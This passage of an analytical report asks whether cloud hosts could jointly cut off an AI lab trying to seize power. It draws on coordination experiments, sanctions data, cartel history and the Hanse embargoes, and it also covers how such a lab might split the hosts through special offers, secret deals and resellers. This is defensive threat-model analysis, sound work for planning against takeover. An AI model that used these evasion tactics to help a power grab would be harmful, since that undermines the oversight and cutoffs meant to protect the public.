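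But Robert Aumann had conjectured that such messages would work only if the sender had no reason to lie. In another version of the game, a player who plays safe earns 900 if the other takes the risk and 700 if both play safe. A player who intends to play safe therefore has a reason to promise cooperation, so that the other will take the risk. Clark, Kay and Sefton compared this game with the earlier one and found evidence for the conjecture.

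Backfilling creates the same problem for hosts. With L = 100, a host that plans to stay gets −50 if its three rivals also stay and −26 if they all leave, so it would gain by persuading them that it was about to leave. Without backfilling, it would get −50 in both cases and have no reason to lie. Private assurances between hosts are therefore less reliable than the success of two-way messages in the simpler game suggests, and visible steps such as ending a contract should be more credible.

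Expecting to meet again can also change how people behave before they have any record of each other to judge. In another experiment in the survey, Clark and Sefton had students play a similar two-person game. In the first round, about 30 percent chose the risky option if they would get a new partner each time, compared with about 60 percent if they would keep the same one. That is a large effect, but it would not be enough for a withdrawal that needs everyone to take part. If four hosts each had a 60 percent chance of leaving, independently of each other, all four would leave only about 13 percent of the time.

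Letting players see every individual choice has had less consistent effects than letting them talk. Devetag and Ortmann report that full information seems to help small groups, but there are exceptions. Crawford notes that announcing everyone's effort made little difference in the original experiment. Seeing who has defected may matter more when the other players can respond.

### Punishing free riders and firms

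Fehr and Gächter (1999) gave students that power in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*. They put 112 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute to a common project. Each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the contributor lost a net 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole gained 0.6. As in a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player would contribute nothing, no matter what the others did.

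In half of the rounds, students saw what each member of their group had contributed and could then pay to punish one another. Each punishment point took away a tenth of the target's income for that round. One point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30. Some groups stayed together for ten rounds, while others changed members every round. Students earned an average of $34 for a session of about two hours.

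| Groups | Average contribution in the last round, no punishment | Average contribution in the last round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled every round | 1.9 tokens | 12.3 tokens |
| Same four students throughout | 3.2 tokens | 18.2 tokens |

In the stable groups with punishment, 82.5 percent of students contributed all 20 tokens in the last round. Eight of the ten groups came close to full cooperation, while the other two finished with average contributions of 13.5 and 10.5 tokens. Students who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the rest of their stable group received an average of 6.8 punishment points.

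This is probably the most encouraging result for a joint withdrawal. The groups were the same size as the set of main hosts, and students kept cooperating in the final round, when punishing others could bring them no future benefit. In the cartel calculation, cooperation failed when a recurring risk of seizure made future profits too uncertain. People who punish out of anger, as Fehr and Gächter think their students did, don't need those profits as a motive. But in the experiment, punishment was immediate and nothing could prevent it. A host that helps a lab seize power may be able to hide what it is supplying, and by the time its rivals respond, they may be unable to punish it.

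People will also pay to punish companies, though this doesn't always change what companies do. In one experimental retail market, a sudden rise in firms' costs raised prices, and consumers often responded with boycotts. The boycotts failed to hold prices down even when the experimenters had completely removed the consumers' collective action problem. They seemed mainly to punish price rises that looked unfair.

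Fatas, Morales and Sonntag (2020), in *Empowering consumers to reduce corporate tax avoidance*, found that boycotts over tax avoidance were more effective. Players acting as consumers saw ratings of how much tax each firm paid and boycotted those that avoided it, at a cost to themselves. Firms anticipated this and paid more tax, though they also raised their prices. When firms could choose whether to disclose their ratings, the effect disappeared in large markets. Customers of a rogue lab would also need information that the lab controls. Hosts depend on changing the leaders' minds less than customers do, because losing computing capacity can stop an attempt whether or not the leaders give in.

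### Runs with public and private information

Morris and Shin's theory predicts whether a group will act together by assuming that each member has some small private uncertainty. In *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001) tested the theory with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. A *speculative attack* is a wave of selling that forces a government to devalue its currency. It resembles a run because selling is profitable only if enough others sell too.

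The students played in groups of 15. Each chose between a sure payment of 20 or 50 points and a risky option that paid Y points if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. The higher Y was, the fewer students it took. In the most common version, a Y of 44 required nine of the 15. Everyone learned the exact value of Y in about half of the sessions, while in the others each student received a private estimate within 10 points of it. Students earned an average of 14 to 22 euros, depending on the session.

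Nearly all the students adopted a cut-off, taking the safe payment when Y was below it and the risky option when Y was above it. The table compares the theory's cut-offs in the most common version with the values of Y at which the risky option began to succeed.

| Sure payment | Information about Y | Predicted cut-off | Observed cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Public | 44 | 40 |
| 20 | Private | 42 | 44 |
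| 50 | Public | 64 | 53 |
| 50 | Private | 66 | 55 |

The theory predicted students' behavior well when the sure payment was low, but when it was high, they acted together much more readily than predicted. The global-games calculation may therefore underestimate how readily partners with a lot to give up would withdraw together.

Public information made joint action only slightly more likely. Across all versions of the experiment, it lowered the cut-off by about 2.5 points, which raised the chance of a successful attack by roughly 3 percentage points. The published paper, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004), also describes the differences in behaviour as small. This weakens the argument that a public leak would have much more effect than private warnings, but doesn't refute it. The students with private estimates all knew that everyone else had received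 one too, whereas a host that received a private warning might not know whether its rivals had heard anything.

Heinemann notes in *Sunspots in Global Games* that Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter also observed behaviour close to the theory's predictions. In *The Power of Sunspots*, Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017) gave players random signals that did not affect their payoffs. Players still coordinated on a signal when it was public and conspicuous, much as Diamond and Dybvig's depositors might run because of sunspots. A dramatic headline might therefore set off a run by a lab's investors even if it gave them no new information.

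Partners also differ in size and in how much they stand to lose. *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games* (Heinemann 2024) studied games with unequal players. The full theory predicted individual choices less well than a simple rule, under which each player treats every possible share of participants as equally likely and chooses the best response. We used the same rule to estimate that a host would leave only if L were above 176. The experiment makes that estimate somewhat more credible as a description of how people decide, although backfilling makes the hosts' game different.

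### When a seller can make separate offers

In most of these games the experimenter fixed the payoffs in advance, but a rogue lab would try to change them. In *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009), an experiment that tests the theory of the same name, one player acted as a seller and designed exclusive contracts for the buyers in order to keep a competitor out.

Allowing buyers to talk to each other made exclusion less likely and forced the seller to offer better terms when every buyer had to get the same offer. Talking no longer protected buyers when the seller could make them different offers. Sellers responded to it with divide-and-conquer offers, and exclusion was more likely among buyers who could talk if offers could differ than if they had to be the same. A hotline or industry forum for hosts could therefore fail if the lab can offer one of them a special deal.

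In their working paper, Landeo and Spier also found that exclusion was significantly more common when the seller chose the buyers' payoffs than when the experimenters fixed them. Experiments with fixed payoffs may therefore make a joint withdrawal look easier than it would be against an active opponent. *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (Landeo and Spier 2012) reports a later experiment in which a fourth player acted as the competitor. Communication between the competitor and the buyers helped the buyers coordinate. A government that wanted the hosts to withdraw might be able to help them coordinate in a similar way.

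The evidence on secret offers conflicts. Landeo and Spier found that secrecy made it harder for the seller to exclude rivals profitably. Boone, Müller and Suetens (2009), in *Naked exclusion*, found that discrimination increased exclusion only when the seller could approach buyers one after another and in secret. The second result suggests that requiring hosts to disclose their deals with a lab would help them, but the first suggests it might not.

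Approaching buyers in turn is more clearly effective. In *Naked exclusion in the lab* (2011), Boone, Müller and Suetens find that sellers who did this excluded the competitor significantly more often than sellers who made all their offers at once. The published version reports that sellers had to pay substantial amounts, because buyers were more likely to accept when the payment was higher, even though in theory later buyers should sign for almost nothing once they see that exclusion is inevitable. A lab might likewise need real money to keep a host, not just a promise it never has to honour, at a time when other partners were leaving.

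### From students to cloud companies

Students in these games could usually change their choices every round without penalty, and many of the best results came after several rounds of practice. Cloud hosts have long contracts and might face a rogue lab only once, so the first round may be a better guide to their behavior. In the large groups, first-round choices were spread widely across the range.

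Students also knew exactly what each choice paid. A board would have to estimate how likely the seizure was, what it would cost the company and whether leaving would help. It would have lawyers and analysts to help, and more reason to think carefully than a student risking 60 cents. But lawyers might object to the measures that worked best in the laboratory. Rivals who discuss dropping a customer may break antitrust law, and directors who want to punish another company out of anger would have to justify the expense to shareholders.

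None of the findings above is established for professionals. The main experiments on group size, punishment and speculative attacks all used students, and Devetag and Ortmann complained in 2006 that coordination research had paid little attention to whether its results held outside the laboratory. The replications are good evidence that large groups of students fail in the minimum-effort game when they can't talk, but much weaker evidence about four companies whose executives know each other and have billions of dollars at stake.

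## Statistical studies of economic sanctions

Governments face a choice like the cloud hosts' when they consider imposing *economic sanctions*, which are limits on trade, aid or finance meant to make another country change its policy. Each government that joins gives up business that those staying out can take over. Researchers have collected hundreds of such cases, and the stakes in them are far higher than in laboratory experiments.

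Drezner's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000) reported that, for years, repeated tests had found either no link or a negative link between cooperation among countries and the success of their sanctions. These results were puzzling because sanctions by many countries leave the target with fewer alternative partners than sanctions by one, and so ought to work better.

### Coalitions that fall apart

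Drezner used a collection of sanctions cases from 1914 to 1990 assembled by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, but left cases that ended in regular military force out of the main tests. One country usually leads a sanctions effort, and the collection includes a grade for how much help that country got from others. The costs in the table are percentages of the target's gross national product (GNP). The last two columns separate cases by whether an international organisation, such as the United Nations, backed the sanctions.

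| Cooperation with the leading country | Cases | Share of target's trade affected | Cost to target, no organisation | Cost to target, with organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 18.0% | 1.04% | 0.10% |
| Minor | 24 | 20.3% | 2.19% | 0.18% |
| Modest | 15 | 38.2% | 1.00% | 2.35% |
| Significant | 10 | 56.2% | 3.27% | 3.73% |

Broad coalitions were rare. They hurt their targets but did not win more concessions from them. One possible explanation is that countries form coalitions mainly over issues on which the target will never yield. A second is that a coalition has to rally around a principle, such as respect for borders, and then can't accept a compromise. A third is that coalitions form but fail to hold, because each member would rather trade with the target while the others abstain. The second is a problem of bargaining and the third one of enforcement, a distinction Drezner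 took from Fearon's model.

The data gave little support to the explanations based on stubborn targets and rigid principles. Cooperation was not significantly linked to territorial disputes or to hostility between the leading country and the target, and sanctions over violated sovereignty did not last longer than others.

The explanation based on enforcement did much better. Drezner graded the target's concessions from 0 to 4 and estimated how they varied with the level of cooperation, the support of an international organisation, and other factors such as the economic damage. Without an organisation's support, each step up in cooperation was associated with smaller concessions (a coefficient of −0.594, with a t-statistic of −2.78, significant at the 1 percent level). With that support, the coefficient was 0.915 higher, at 0.321, so each step was associated with larger concessions. These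 coefficients come from an ordered probit, a model that places ranked outcomes on a hidden scale, so only their signs and relative sizes are meaningful.

With economic damage held fixed, the combined coefficients put a coalition with significant cooperation but no organisation behind it 1.78 below a country acting alone, and the same coalition with an organisation's support 0.48 above. Adding the extra damage that such coalitions did on average changes these figures to roughly 1.3 below and 1.0 above. The estimated advantage of organised coalitions is less certain, because only 24 episodes had an organisation's support and the separate coefficient for that support is imprecise. The evidence is stronger for Drezner's warning that improvised coalitions do worse than a country acting alone.

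A coalition can fail because private traders smuggle goods to the target or because member governments openly drop out, which is called *backsliding*. If smuggling were the main problem, coalitions without an organisation would do the target no more economic harm than a single country does. But the harm rose with cooperation whether or not an organisation was involved, so Drezner blamed backsliding. A target that expects backsliding has good reason to hold out.

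The American grain embargo of the Soviet Union shows how quickly cooperation on sanctions can collapse. President Carter announced the embargo after the invasion of Afghanistan. Eight days later, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised to limit their own sales and not exploit it. Argentina, the most reluctant, joined because it believed the others all wanted to take part. A few days later, the Soviets offered Argentina 25 percent above the market price, and its agriculture minister announced that it would not participate. By April 1980 Argentina had signed a five-year deal with the Soviets. Australia and then Canada increased their sales too, and the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year. President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

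This was a divide-and-conquer offer, and only one party had to accept it for it to work. Making the offer cost the Soviets money, as it did for those who made such offers in laboratory experiments. A cloud host that joined a withdrawal only because everyone else seemed to be joining would be the obvious one for an AI lab to approach with a similar offer.

According to Drezner, international organisations keep such members in line mostly by means other than punishment. They can arrange payments to members with the most to lose, as they did for Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq. They give governments a place to reassure each other, and they give political leaders an excuse to resist exporters at home, since breaking with the organisation would damage something the country values for other reasons. Threats to punish a deserter are less credible because the remaining members would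 have to bear the losses from a second set of sanctions. The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment did punish free riders at their own expense, but they gave up only a token or two, far less than a country would lose in a trade war.

Cloud hosts have no comparable body for cutting off a customer. A government could do much of what such a body does, for example by compensating the host with the largest contract. Backsliding might also matter less if the lab's attempt were over in days. If the company instead took the slower route to power and spent years building up its industry, a coalition would have to hold together through many offers like the one to Argentina.

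### Why newer data give a different answer

*Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (Bapat and Morgan, 2009) repeated the comparison using a newer dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES). It found that sanctions by several countries worked more often than sanctions by one, as policymakers had supposed.

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) extended the collection from 888 cases to 1,412 and found the same pattern. The target gave in at least partly in 51 percent of cases with multilateral sanctions and 31 percent of cases with unilateral ones. These raw rates do not account for what the dispute was about or how much damage the sanctions did.

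Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each collection counts. The older one is weighted towards prominent disputes, and its cases lasted 6.4 years on average, compared with 2.4 years in TIES. TIES also includes 567 cases that never went beyond a threat, and 672 of its cases are purely trade disputes, such as those over tariffs. A government may well give way on a tariff when it would never give up a territory or a weapons programme.

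The two collections also treat cooperation differently. Drezner's measure has four levels of support for the leading country. TIES records several senders in one case if they coordinated their efforts or made identical demands, and may otherwise split them into separate cases. A loose coalition that counts as cooperation in the older data could therefore appear in TIES as several countries acting alone. The overall success rate in TIES ranges from 27 to 56 percent, depending on whether negotiated settlements count as successes and how cases with unknown outcomes are treated.

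Bapat and Morgan found support for one theory of when coalitions should do badly. Members of a coalition can easily agree on whether the target has met a single demand. But if the coalition makes several demands, its members may care about different ones, and the target can try to satisfy only some members. On this theory, multilateral sanctions with several demands work better than unilateral ones only when an international organisation enforces them. However, the data contained few multilateral cases with several demands, as Walentek notes in *Instrumental or Symbolic?* (2019), so a few coding errors could have produced the result.

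If this theory is right, the hosts should make one demand that is easy to check, such as stopping the training run, rather than a list that also covers the lab's management, military contracts and safety policy.

International organisations matter in both sets of data. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) reports regressions on all 262,143 possible combinations of 18 factors that researchers had linked to success. This guards against results that depend on a convenient choice of control variables. Two factors were robustly associated with success for both threats and imposed sanctions: the involvement of an international institution and severe costs to the target. The number of sanctioning countries was not one of them.

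Organisations might tend to back sanctions that would have succeeded anyway, and the regressions can't rule this out. But the higher success rate in TIES doesn't show that hosts could do without an organisation's support. Lab leaders trying to take over a country have more in common with the stubborn governments in the older data than with a government that has set a tariff too high.

### When governments spare their own firms

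A government that joins sanctions still has to make its own companies obey. *When Are Sanctions Effective?* (Bapat and Kwon, 2015) uses game theory to analyze when a government will enforce them. Sanctions stop its companies from selling to the target, but foreign competitors can keep selling. The government may therefore announce sanctions and then let its companies evade them, so that they don't lose the market to those competitors.

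In the model, sanctions are most likely to succeed when the sanctioning country's firm has a moderate share of the target's market. A simple example gives the intuition. Suppose the target's market is worth 100 in profits, the government will let its firm lose up to 40, and the target's chance of giving in equals the share of its supply that disappears. A firm with 10 percent of the market can be made to leave, but there is only a 10 percent chance that the target gives in. With 40 percent of the market, the government still enforces the sanctions and the chance is 40 percent. With 70 percent, losing the firm's supply would hurt the target badly, but the government won't accept the loss, so nothing happens. (These numbers are invented, and the original model is richer.)

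Bapat and Kwon test the model's implications on the TIES data. They also draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the model, that sanctions are likely to be imposed only when conditions don't favour their success. This is because a target that can see that sanctions would be enforced and would hurt has good reason to settle before they are imposed.

A host is in the position of both the government and the firm, so it doesn't have to police a reluctant exporter, but it bears the whole loss itself. A host that supplies a tenth of a lab's computing could lose little by leaving, but it would also achieve little. One that supplies most of the computing could stop the lab, but might depend so heavily on the contract that it would never want to. If a lab spreads its computing over several hosts, each departure does it less harm, but each host is also less reluctant to leave.

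### Sanctioning states as competitors

The four-host game assumed that each remaining host gains 8 for every rival that leaves. A later version of Walentek's study derives this kind of gain from the Cournot model, a standard model of competition in which sellers of the same product each decide how much to supply, and the price falls as total supply rises. The study treats two sanctioning states as the sellers and the target as their market.

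Suppose the price is 12 minus the total amount supplied, and production costs nothing. Two sellers then supply 4 each at a price of 4, and each earns 16. If one leaves, the other raises its supply to 6, charges 6 and earns 36. The remaining seller gains 20, more than the 16 its rival loses, and the target's purchases fall by only a quarter, from 8 to 6.

The same calculation works for four hosts:

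| Hosts still selling | Total supplied | Price | Profit per host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 5.76 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 36 |

If three of the four hosts leave, the lab still gets more than 60 percent of what it had, and the remaining host earns over six times its original profit. That is a stronger temptation to stay than in the four-host game, where the remaining host's income rose from 10 to 34.

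But the last host can only do this if it can expand from 2.4 to 6, and data centres take a long time to build. If it can't expand at all, the lab loses three quarters of its supply. The host sells its 2.4 at a price of 9.6 and earns about 23, still four times what it earned before. A shortage of computing capacity therefore makes partial withdrawal much more damaging to the lab, but does little to remove the last host's reason to stay.

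Drezner cites a related result from trade theory that when buyers can easily switch suppliers, a country needs more than half of the world's capacity to produce a good before it can worsen the terms on which a target buys it. No single host owns half of the world's AI computing capacity. The four main hosts together own about 60 percent, by Epoch AI's figures, so they could pass that threshold only by acting together, and then only narrowly.

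In the Cournot model, enforcing sanctions also makes it more profitable for other states to stay out, because a sanctioning state that stops its own firms from cheating leaves more of the market to those that do. Similarly, closing the loopholes in one cloud host's withdrawal could let a competitor charge the lab more.

To explain why states ever cooperate on sanctions, Walentek models this competition as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a state loses c by imposing sanctions and the other state gains b. Cooperation can last if the probability that the two will meet again is at least c/b. For example, if one state loses 4 and the other gains 10, that probability must be at least 0.4. If states meet new partners each time, reputation can sustain cooperation instead, provided they know a partner's past behaviour with probability q ≥ c/b.

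Walentek used the TIES data to test whether multilateral sanctions are more likely when the leading country has a record of commitment to past sanctions, and when it has spent more years in the organisation coordinating them. In the working paper, both were associated with multilateral sanctions. In the later version, which used 1,325 cases, only the country's record had a clear effect of its own. Years of membership helped countries with a weak record but made little difference to those with a moderate or strong one.

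This is moderately encouraging for a withdrawal by hosts, since they know each other well and can see what each has done before. But the study measures reputation by averaging coders' judgments of how committed a country appeared in up to five earlier cases. It also predicts only whether a coalition forms, not whether it lasts, so Argentina's promise to limit grain sales would have counted as cooperation on the day it was made, whether or not Argentina kept it.

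### Sanctions busters and secondary sanctions

A *sanctions buster* is a third party that trades with a sanctioned target for profit, while a *black knight* helps the target for political reasons, usually with aid. The political scientist Bryan Early has done much of the research distinguishing the two. The Soviet Union, as a black knight, supported Cuba for decades at great expense. Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates, was a sanctions buster for Iran. Its merchants imported goods that Iran couldn't buy directly and shipped them across the Gulf.

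*Sleeping with Your Friends' Enemies* (Early, 2009) found that allies of the sanctioning country were especially likely to trade with the target. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is an American security partner, and Turkey, which sold Iran large amounts of gold while Iran was under sanctions, belongs to NATO. Allies' companies often have the money and connections to do this trade well, and the United States is reluctant to punish a government whose bases it uses. Early's later work found that such trade made American sanctions less likely to succeed.

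Political aid is expensive for the giver, so a target of sanctions can lose it when its patron runs short of money or changes its mind, whereas trade is profitable for both sides. In Drezner's regressions, material help from a third government was associated with smaller concessions by the target, but the effect was not statistically significant. The regressions don't measure ordinary trade by third parties, so they can't show whether aid or trade weakens sanctions more.

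Trade can also continue against a government's wishes. The United Nations imposed a trade embargo on Yugoslavia in 1992 and later sent customs inspectors to Macedonia. According to one report that Drezner cites, more than a thousand loaded trucks still passed between Macedonia and Serbia in a typical week. Even Albania, which had no sympathy for the Serbs, couldn't stop the traffic across its border. Similarly, a rogue lab might keep renting a host's machines through a reseller after the host had cut it off.

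Something similar happened on a larger scale after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose steeply, including goods that Western companies could no longer send to Russia, and some of these goods went on to Russian buyers. China, which had not joined the sanctions, replaced much more of the lost supply with its own products. A lab that lost its main hosts would probably look both for small intermediaries, as Russia found in these three countries, and for a very large competitor, as it found in China.

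*Secondary sanctions* are penalties on third parties that keep dealing with the target, and they can make staying less profitable. In December 2023, an American executive order threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. Banks in China, Turkey and the Emirates became much more cautious about Russian payments, including payments for goods that were still legal to sell. Trade continued, but it became slower and more expensive, and some payments moved to smaller banks with less to lose in the United States.

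An earlier American law, the Iran and Libya Sanctions Act of 1996, threatened foreign companies that invested in Iran's energy industry. The European Union and Japan protested, but according to Drezner the law helped to keep almost all foreign capital out. Iran still didn't change its foreign policy. A similar result would be more useful to someone trying to stop a rogue lab than it was to the United States, because the lab couldn't keep operating without machines even if it refused to give in.

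Secondary sanctions also strain the coalition. In 1982, the Reagan administration threatened its NATO allies with a trade war to make them join sanctions against the Soviet Union over martial law in Poland. A dominant cloud host would have trouble making such threats against its competitors, and might break the law by trying. A government could make them easily, unless the lab's leaders had already taken control of it.

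### Threats that nobody had to carry out

Records of imposed sanctions leave out targets that gave in to threats alone. The extended TIES data contain 576 successes, counting negotiated settlements, and 262 of these (45 percent) came before any sanctions began. Drezner's data are much less informative about such cases, which could make coalitions look less effective than they are.

Suppose coalitions threaten 100 targets and single countries threaten another 100. Of the targets facing a coalition, 60 give in at once, and 10 of the remaining 40 give in after sanctions start. Of those facing a single country, 20 give in at once, and 24 of the remaining 80 give in after sanctions start. A researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions finds a success rate of 25 percent for coalitions and 30 percent for single countries. Across all threats, coalitions succeed 70 percent of the time and single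 countries 44 percent.

Bapat and colleagues make this argument about institutions in particular. If everyone knows that sanctions backed by an institution will hurt, only the most determined targets will wait for them to begin.

The deterrence argument about labs depends on the same kind of missing case, because nobody records a success when a lab's leaders decide not to try. The absence of attempts so far is weak evidence that deterrence works, since no lab is known to have had systems that could carry one out. Leaders who do try will probably have already concluded that their partners will stay, or made sure that at least one will.

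### How far hosts resemble governments

Sanctions usually aim to persuade, so they count as a failure if the target government refuses to change course, even if they badly damage its economy. Hosts could stop a lab without persuading anyone, so the low success rates in the sanctions literature probably understate how effective a joint withdrawal would be. Even the broadest coalitions in Drezner's data cost their targets an average of 3.6 percent of GNP, while a lab that lost all its main hosts would lose most of its ability to operate.

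A lab that lost its partners would be affected much faster than a country under sanctions. Successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.5 years, according to figures published by the online magazine Cato Unbound. Countries can live off their own farms, mines and factories during that time, but most labs own few of the machines they use.

In the same figures, sanctions succeeded 46 percent of the time when the countries had been on friendly terms beforehand and 18 percent of the time when they had been hostile. The higher rate seems encouraging because hosts and labs are business partners, but the studies that Bapat and colleagues review have mixed results on friendly targets. Some found sanctions against allies more likely to succeed, some found no difference, and two, including Early's 2011 study, found American sanctions against allies less likely to succeed.

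States also have no court above them that can make them keep their promises, which is much of the reason they need international organisations. The main cloud hosts are all American companies, so they can sign contracts with each other that a court can enforce, and the American government can order them all to stop serving a customer at the same time. Nobody had the power to order Argentina to stop selling grain. A government order to the hosts would solve most of the problems that broke up the grain embargo, so the sanctions record is most relevant if the government is too slow, too divided or too close to the lab to give one.

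## Cartels, merchant embargoes and the law on joint refusals to deal

If no government orders cloud hosts to stop serving a rogue lab, they have to organise the withdrawal themselves, and each has to trust its competitors to turn down profitable business. Cartels depend on the same kind of trust, and many economists expected them to collapse because each member could earn more by cheating.

### How long cartels last

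Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, surveyed a wide range of studies and put the average life of a cartel at about five years. Most of the cartels behind that average fell into two groups, with many breaking up within a year and many others lasting between five and ten years. Some survived for decades. Richard Posner's older study of cartels that the American government prosecuted between 1890 and 1969 put the average at 7.5 years.

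These figures come from cartels that the authorities discovered. Attempts that failed within a week and the cartels that hid best probably left no record. So the figures show that rivals can restrain themselves for years, but not how often they succeed when they try.

If the lab's attempt would be over in a few months, a withdrawal would only have to last as long as a short-lived cartel. But a cartel makes its members money for as long as it lasts, whereas a host that drops a lab loses money every month and could instead keep the lab's business while others withdraw. The cartel record is therefore better evidence that rivals can coordinate than that they will make sacrifices.

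Levenstein and Suslow surveyed cartels and found that cheating ended some of them, but that two other problems were bigger. High prices drew outsiders into the market, and members couldn't agree on how to revise their deal when conditions changed.

Levenstein and Suslow's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011) examines what made international cartels last. Cartels with a compensation scheme (a plan for handling changes in demand) were significantly less likely to break up. Those that retaliated against suspected cheats were significantly more likely to collapse without intervention by the authorities. The retaliation may have been a symptom of collapse rather than its cause, because cartels that are already failing have more cheats to punish. The finding therefore may not contradict Fehr and Gächter's experiment, in which punishment brought students close to full cooperation.

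Hosts could also compensate each other. Suppose one host earns 25 from the lab and the other three earn 5 each. If each of the three pays the first host 5, all four lose 10 by leaving, and the first host has less reason to stay. About a third of the international cartels in the 2011 sample had agreed on transfers between members, so rivals can arrange such payments even when they have to hide them.

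### Catching a host that cheats

In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler argued that a cartel's main difficulty is detecting secret price cuts. A member that cheats to win many customers has to offer its lower price to many people, and one of them may talk. If rivals have a 1 percent chance of hearing about each secret offer, they have a 63 percent chance of hearing about at least one of 100 offers and are almost certain to hear about at least one of 1,000. Stigler concluded that collusion works better against many small buyers than against a few large ones.

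A rogue lab is the hardest case for a cartel because it is a single, very large buyer. A host that cheats has to make only one secret offer, by Stigler's arithmetic. But a ban on all sales is easier to police than a minimum price, because any sale breaks it. A contract big enough to keep a frontier lab running would also fill whole data centres, and the host's staff, its electricity supplier and perhaps its shareholders might notice. Small sales through a reseller would be much harder to find.

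Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed that suspicion can break up cooperation even when nobody cheats. In their model, firms see the market price but not each other's output, so they can't tell whether a low price is due to cheating or weak demand. Whenever the price falls below a trigger level, all of them return to ordinary competition for a fixed period before trying to cooperate again. In equilibrium nobody cheats, but price wars still break out when demand is weak. The firms have to go through with these price wars because cheating would otherwise be profitable.

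Suppose the hosts have cut off a lab but its models keep running. The lab may be using its own machines, a smaller cloud company or one of the four hosts. If the hosts react to suspicion as the firms in the model do, they will start serving the lab again. If the chance of a false alarm were 5 percent each month, a figure invented for illustration, the withdrawal would have a 46 percent chance of breaking down within a year even if every host kept to it. False alarms would matter little if the withdrawal only had to last a month.

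The four main hosts meet two of the usual conditions for a successful cartel, since they are few and compete with each other year after year, but they lack the others. Cartels do best when orders are small and regular, because a member that cheats then gains little before its rivals respond. In the earlier cartel example, a cheating member gained 8 a year until the others responded and lost 6 a year from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, it gains 8 and loses 54 if the others can respond after one year. If it signs a contract that locks in the extra business for six years, it gains about 37 and loses about 32, so cheating is profitable.

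A cartel also works better when its members can see each other's terms, but cloud contracts are mostly confidential. And the four hosts can't stop outsiders from serving the lab, since other companies own about 40 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Levenstein and Suslow found that entry was one of the two main problems for cartels, and a lab that had just lost its hosts would offer to pay new ones very high prices.

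### How the Hanse closed Bruges

Medieval merchants organised one of the best-documented trade embargoes that held. The ruler of a foreign city where they traded could tax them unfairly, seize their goods or let local people rob them. In *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) used a repeated game and historical records to argue that guilds protected merchants by making the threat of an embargo credible.

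Merchants needed a guild because an embargo by all of them is a much stronger threat to a ruler than one victim staying away. Suppose ten merchants trade in a city. The first is worth 10 a year to the ruler, the second 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth. If the ruler robs the tenth merchant and only that merchant stays away, the ruler loses 1 a year. If all ten stay away, the ruler loses 55.

But an embargo also gives merchants a reason to break it. Once all ten merchants have left, the first to return is worth 10 to the ruler, who therefore has a strong reason to treat that merchant well. Knowing this, the merchant can trust the ruler's promise of safety. Greif and colleagues conclude that merchants needed a way to punish members who broke an embargo. Similarly, a lab that has lost three of its four hosts would have a strong reason to treat the fourth well, so that host could trust the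 lab's promises more than before, at least while the lab still needed it.

In 1280, German and other foreign merchants moved their trade from Bruges to the nearby town of Aardenburg, and they returned two years later when Bruges offered better terms. Bruges then respected the rights of the other foreigners but kept ignoring those of the Germans. Greif and colleagues attribute the difference to the weakness of the German organisation, which could give orders to the Germans in Bruges but not to all those who might come to trade in their place.

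In 1284 a group of German towns stopped shipping grain and beer to Norway, but merchants from Bremen refused to join in. The other towns punished Bremen by shutting its merchants out of all the German trading posts abroad. These towns grew into the *Hanse*, or Hanseatic League, and exclusion from it became the standard penalty.

By 1358, when the Hanse declared another embargo on Bruges, it was threatening to permanently exclude any town or merchant that disobeyed. Bruges tried to divide the towns by offering them special privileges individually. Kampen, which was outside the Hanse, accepted, but Cologne, a member, refused. Bruges gave in two years later, and the merchants had their new rights written down in great detail so that the city couldn't reinterpret them.

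The embargo held even though some outsiders broke it, because they couldn't replace what the Hanse had supplied. A withdrawal by the hosts might not hold, since one host may be enough to keep a lab running. The hosts also have nothing like the trading posts, which every German merchant needed and the other towns could close. The nearest equivalent is probably the supply of new Nvidia chips, which most hosts want badly. Nvidia could refuse to sell to a host that kept serving the lab, but this would work slowly, and Google and Amazon also design their own chips.

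Economists disagree about how important the punishment was. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, reworked the model and found that guilds didn't need to enforce embargoes on their own members, provided they could restrict membership. This doesn't help the hosts either, because they can't control who builds a data centre.

### When a joint refusal is illegal

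American companies that copied the Hanse would risk breaking the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing among competitors, as illegal *per se*, so the companies can't defend them by pointing to their good effects. Courts judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A group boycott, or joint refusal to deal, can fall into either category.

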